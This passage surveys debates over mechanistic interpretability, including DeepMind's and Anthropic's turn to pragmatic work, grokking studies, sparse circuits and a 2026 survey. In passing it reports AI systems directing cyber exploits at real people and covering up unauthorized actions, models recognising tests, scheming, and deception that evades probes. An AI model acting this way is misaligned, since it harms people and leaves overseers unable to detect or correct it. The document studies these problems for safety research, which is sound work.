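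The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason it gave for changing course. For much of 2024, the team judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with few active components. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a given score meant or how low the error had to be. It learned more from testing them on practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing, and then cut back this research. The team writes that the field's useful results came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding" and that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far off. It can't rule out that such work would succeed with more time and investment, and it doesn't call the work useless or ask others to stop.

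The team's view of toy models is the part of the new policy that most affects research on arithmetic. For open-ended exploration, the team recommends settings that look valuable from several points of view. It excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models with deliberately planted behaviors, because a researcher could easily spend months on quirks that do not generalize. The team still thinks such projects can be great, but it holds them to a higher standard for having a convincing North Star and proxy task.

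The modular-addition project would have met only half of this standard. It had a reasonable North Star, early warning of dangerous abilities. The natural proxy task would have been to forecast when a network's accuracy was about to jump, and Nanda and colleagues could not do that. The team also warns researchers against getting "nerd-sniped" by interesting but unimportant problems, a word Nanda had used in 2022 to explain how the project began. To guard against this, it recommends a time limit. Internally, the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and it advises researchers who want to continue without a proxy task to extend the deadline only once.

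The statement's eight authors include Nanda, who is listed first, Bilal Chughtai, who led the study of group operations, and Josh Engels, who co-led the study that found circles for weekdays and months. The statement also thanks people who had made similar points earlier, including Lawrence Chan, a co-author of both the modular-addition and the group-operations papers, and Buck Shlegeris, whose team at Redwood Research had given up interpretability in 2023. These people know the small networks well, so their doubts about them should be taken seriously. But the new policy also suits a team inside Google, which can work on frontier models and has the staff to take on a series of practical tasks. A student with one graphics card may learn more from a small network.

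### Anthropic's change a year later

For most of its history, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has turned to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey was also the lead author of the study that traced Claude's two paths to 95.

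The practical work aims to detect misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behavior. The team also continues to do basic research on how models think and generalize from training. But it now describes a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction, so a component-by-component account is only one kind of description it might look for.

Anthropic's reasons differ from DeepMind's. Lindsey begins with new demands on the team rather than the failure of old methods. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Anthropic has to find out why and explain it to the public, and it has published investigations of several such incidents, including one involving cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on what a model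 was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic also worries that written reasoning will become a less reliable guide to this thinking as models do more of it internally, a shift that both Anthropic and OpenAI have observed in their newest models.

These reasons would hold even if complete reverse engineering were going well, because someone who has to explain last month's incident can't wait years for a full account of the model. They are therefore weaker evidence about whether complete reverse engineering is achievable than DeepMind's record with sparse autoencoders.

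The two laboratories also disagree about how closely a measurable task should guide research. By Google DeepMind's account, Lindsey's group at Anthropic picks an interesting question and tries features, probes and steering until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking the final answer but is wary of relying on them before then. DeepMind's team considers the group unusually successful with this approach and doubts that most researchers could match it without stricter limits.

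### What Nanda now values in the grokking work

Nanda had become doubtful about the modular-addition results well before DeepMind's announcement. When a reader of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* called it some of the most significant alignment work in recent years, Nanda disagreed and asked why the reader thought so. Nanda posted a longer assessment under the same work, as a self-review for the Alignment Forum's review of the year 2022.

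Nanda is proud of the work, more as proof that reverse engineering is possible than for its specific results, but writes that he was partly lucky in his choice of problem. Grokking already interested people who didn't care about interpretability, and the analysis was unusually easy because the network was small and the task was clean.

This judgment is fair, but it also limits the proof's value. If the analysis succeeded because the problem was unusually easy, it showed that at least one trained network can be understood but gave little indication of how many others can. Researchers later had to study pretrained models to answer that question, and they still disagree about how those models add. Nanda has since recommended the paper to newcomers as exceptionally rigorous, while remarking that nothing important in the field has properly built on it.

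### Who came into the field, and at what cost

The other benefit Nanda claims is that the project drew people into mechanistic interpretability. To encourage this, the 2022 write-up ended with a list of open questions and recommended the topic as a first project, because the networks are tiny and anyone can train one in a free online notebook. Nanda also used it to advertise for a research assistant. Shortly before joining DeepMind, Nanda discussed the paper on AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, while working independently and producing teaching materials for the field.

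Others took up the problem quickly. In August 2023, Pearce and Ghandeharioun commented in *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability* on how many people had been looking into it. Their longer article for PAIR, a research group at Google, uses a tiny grokking network to introduce general readers to what they call an "exciting emerging field". The studies of the Clock and the Pizza and of group operations followed directly from the modular-addition result, and at least one researcher has written that the modular-addition paper got them into the field.

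It's harder to say how much of the field's growth this explains. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Over the same years, language models became famous and Anthropic published its work on sparse autoencoders, so many of these people would probably have joined anyway. Nanda's impression is that most of the paper's effect on recruitment came from its spread on Twitter, and less from its publication at an academic conference.

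It is just as uncertain how much this research took away from other safety work. Nanda concedes in his self-review that, at the margin, alignment researchers may already be putting too much effort into mechanistic interpretability. But he also notes that many people come to the field out of scientific interest, which is a reason to think the loss was smaller than it looks. Someone who joined because of trigonometry in a small transformer might not have worked on safety otherwise. No one seems to have published a count of how many newcomers gave up other safety work to study these networks, or of how many later moved on to it, as Chughtai did. The networks cost almost nothing to train, so the research mainly took skilled researchers' time.

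In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours on graphics processors. They warn that devoting so many resources to large-scale interpretability could delay protections that work sooner, such as behavioral safeguards and safety training. If the modular-addition result made this work look more promising than it was, the indirect loss could be larger than the hours people spent on small networks, though nobody has shown that the result had this effect.

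### The critics who objected earlier

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had rejected the whole approach for years and left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that no one should expect to reduce them to a short account of their parts. They recommended starting with a model's overall representations of concepts such as honesty and working downward. After DeepMind's announcement, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for publicly changing course and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He also blamed what he saw as a culture of genius worship around the field's founders.

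The argument from complexity is a strong objection to seeking a complete account of a model, but a weaker one to interpretability in general. To suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers needed access to the model's internals but not an account of all its parts. They started from a concept and looked for a direction that matched it, which is also close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted.

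In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of posts, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper criticized the field for demonstrating its tools on toy problems and hand-picked examples and seldom comparing them with simpler alternatives. On a toy problem, a person can skip the hardest step by guessing the mechanism and then confirming it. In modular addition, for example, a plot of numbers in a ring had already pointed to the answer. DeepMind's team now accepts much of this criticism, credits Casper among those who made the same points earlier, and tells researchers to compare new methods with baselines.

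Casper still saw value in looking inside models, and Barez and colleagues draw on a 2024 paper by Casper and others to make that case in their survey. Suppose testers find that a model will give bomb-making instructions if the user threatens to delete it. They then know that the safeguard fails, but not why, which part of the model is responsible or how to repair it.

### The case for full understanding

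Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to the pragmatic turn within days, writing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that claims that the original program is dead are exaggerated. Gao added in a comment that this was a personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's team.

Gao gives two reasons for wanting to understand a network fully. First, it may be the only way to choose between explanations that predict the same outward behavior, for example when a model might be scheming. Similarly, a programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values at a time may form a misleading picture. With a debugger, the programmer sees the program's internal state and discovers several false assumptions at once. Second, future systems will probably differ greatly from today's, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop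 working.

Gao also disputes that the ambitious program lacks a way to measure progress, and proposes two measures. Researchers can replace a component's real activity with the activity their description predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. They can also test a circuit by causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research developed. The goal is still far away, since every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of such measures. Researchers therefore have to use weaker versions for now and make them stricter over time.

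Gao's main evidence is OpenAI's work on sparse circuits. The team trains small transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. Gao compares the circuits in these models with one that researchers found in GPT-2 Small in 2022, for the sentences about Mary and John that Schiffman later used. That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and the researchers did not try to explain the MLPs. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviors that Gao considers about equally complex, and a person can often understand such a circuit within a day.

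OpenAI's test of these circuits is somewhat stricter too. The researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over general training text, whereas earlier work used the average over examples of the task. But averages can make an explanation look better than it is, as they did for the five-digit adder that Quirke and colleagues studied. Gao acknowledges that OpenAI's test is weaker than full causal scrubbing. Random neurons in the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

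A larger difficulty is that OpenAI builds models that are easy to understand, whereas an auditor has to examine a model that somebody else trained for other purposes. The researchers who analyzed modular addition also trained the models they studied. Gao guesses that the method could be extended to existing models, perhaps by linking a sparse model to a small part of an ordinary one. The next target is only an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. Gao does not expect sparse circuits to reach frontier models directly, but hopes that what researchers learn from each model will help with the next.

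A reader of Gao's post questioned whether the goal makes sense. Answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer, which means accounting for the whole model. In practice, some attention heads work against the behavior that others produce, and when researchers remove one part, others may compensate. The reader asked why the program should be called ambitious instead of pragmatic if its supporters settle for answers that are only more reliable. The reader still wanted such research to continue, because it seems more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

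Another reader made the best argument on Gao's side. Suppose a probe detects deception and developers keep adjusting the model until the probe no longer detects any. They may have removed the deception, or they may have selected a model that deceives in a way the probe misses. Someone who understands the mechanism has a better chance of telling these apart and can correct the cause. This argument shows why fuller understanding would be valuable, but not that researchers can reach it before they need it. The reader thought they still might, if powerful AI is more than a few years away and AI systems can do much of the work. A third reader proposed returning to one-layer models and understanding them completely before moving on to two layers and then four, which is nearly the opposite of DeepMind's advice.

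### Curiosity as a research strategy

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to how DeepMind's team chooses its projects. In a comment on the announcement, he argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world before they had the theories. Ngo sees pragmatic interpretability as part of a wider retreat, in which safety researchers aim for modest reductions in risk and no longer try to understand intelligence, though he considers it more principled than most other examples.

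Google DeepMind's team had anticipated the objection and partly agrees. It accepts that the most important insights might come from undirected research, though its members disagree about how much of this research to support. The team wants some researchers to continue it but thinks too many already do it, because they enjoy it. Replying below Ngo's comment, one commenter argued that modest improvements account for the vast majority of progress in the world. Another pointed out that scientific curiosity had also driven AI development and so helped create the danger.

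Research on modular addition is a fair example of what Ngo wants to protect, since it began from curiosity and gained a safety rationale later. But its having little direct use can't settle the dispute, because supporters of undirected research already expect most projects to produce little and a few to justify the rest. They would have to show that some other project of this kind produced a breakthrough that planned work would have missed. DeepMind's team would have to show that its time limits would not have stopped such a project early.

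By 2026, critics had come to object that the pragmatic approach gives up on understanding altogether. Barez and colleagues call the steering of Sonnet 4.5 a concrete gain, but say it does not fully explain how the model recognizes a test. They also argue that developers who rely only on methods that ignore a model's internals lose the incentive to find out how its abilities and failures arise. In their view, this may not matter for the next release but could hold back science and regulation in the long run. DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can itself be about understanding, since researchers can derive a surprising prediction from their explanation and check whether it comes true. On this view, the team gave up only on a complete explanation. Even so, a string of successful predictions may leave most of a model unexplained.

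### More readable neurons

Complete reverse engineering had looked so hard partly because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The most famous example, a neuron in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron wherever they do not interfere. If this is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network, and they developed sparse autoencoders largely to do this.

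In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI and now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the evidence for this view had been misread. Cammarata had once found that evidence convincing. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer contained almost no neurons that researchers could easily interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and says weak tools made the problem look worse. With the same model size and training data, but with design improvements that engineers later introduced for other reasons, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. If so, researchers could study neurons directly and use large numbers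 of AI agents to run the experiments.

Anthropic reported a compatible result the following month in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

Cammarata presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis. AI researchers responded with both praise and skepticism, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work while the company discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

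If the findings hold up, researchers could skip the second network and the errors it introduces. They would not have to wonder whether a lookup table in an attribution graph belongs to Claude or only to the transcoder. But research on arithmetic shows that much work remains after the neurons are readable. In modular addition, researchers could describe most neurons with a simple formula almost two years before Yip and colleagues explained how such neurons jointly produce the answer. In pretrained models, most of the important neurons for arithmetic seem to follow simple rules, but researchers still dispute whether those rules form a single procedure.

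The neuron findings therefore make complete reverse engineering more plausible, but not much closer. They have not led Anthropic to return to it, and the company published its new priorities only weeks after its own neuron result.

### The November 2026 survey

Fazl Barez, who led the survey of interpretability for safety, also co-wrote the study of addition in known-good networks. Nanda and Gao, who are on opposite sides of the dispute, both commented on the survey. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research programs and recommend neither for every purpose. They rate the pragmatic program as quick to have an impact, easy to apply to large models and moderately robust to deception by the model. They rate the ambitious program as slow and hard to scale but highly robust to deception.

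That last rating is for a method that researchers do not yet have for any frontier model, and other parts of the survey give reasons to doubt it. Barez and colleagues cite the dispute over group operations, in which two careful accounts proved incomplete, to warn that even a rigorous explanation is only the best one that current evidence supports. Being wrong about how a network combines permutations does no harm, but an auditor who accepted a wrong explanation of why a model appears honest might approve a dangerous model.

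Barez and colleagues therefore ask auditors to state how much of a model they have examined. For example, auditors should report that they found no deception circuit among the tenth of components with the highest influence scores, not that the model contains no such circuit. They also warn of a "complete understanding" trap, in which developers postpone useful systems while waiting for an explanation that may never come, even though partial understanding and good behavioral safeguards might have been enough. They would divide funding among interpretability, behavioral tests, training methods, monitoring and governance.

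They find that many researchers have taken for granted that understanding a model makes it safer. They call this assumption "largely untested" and write that the usefulness of mechanistic interpretability for safety "remains debated". To test it, researchers would have to attempt the same safety task with and without access to a model's internals and compare the results, as AuditBench did for planted behaviors.

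In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend complete reverse engineering to anyone who needs to guarantee that a model lacks a harmful behavior over the long term, though they do not restore it as a general goal. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic promises such a guarantee in its new agenda, and researchers have so far completed proofs only for very small networks.
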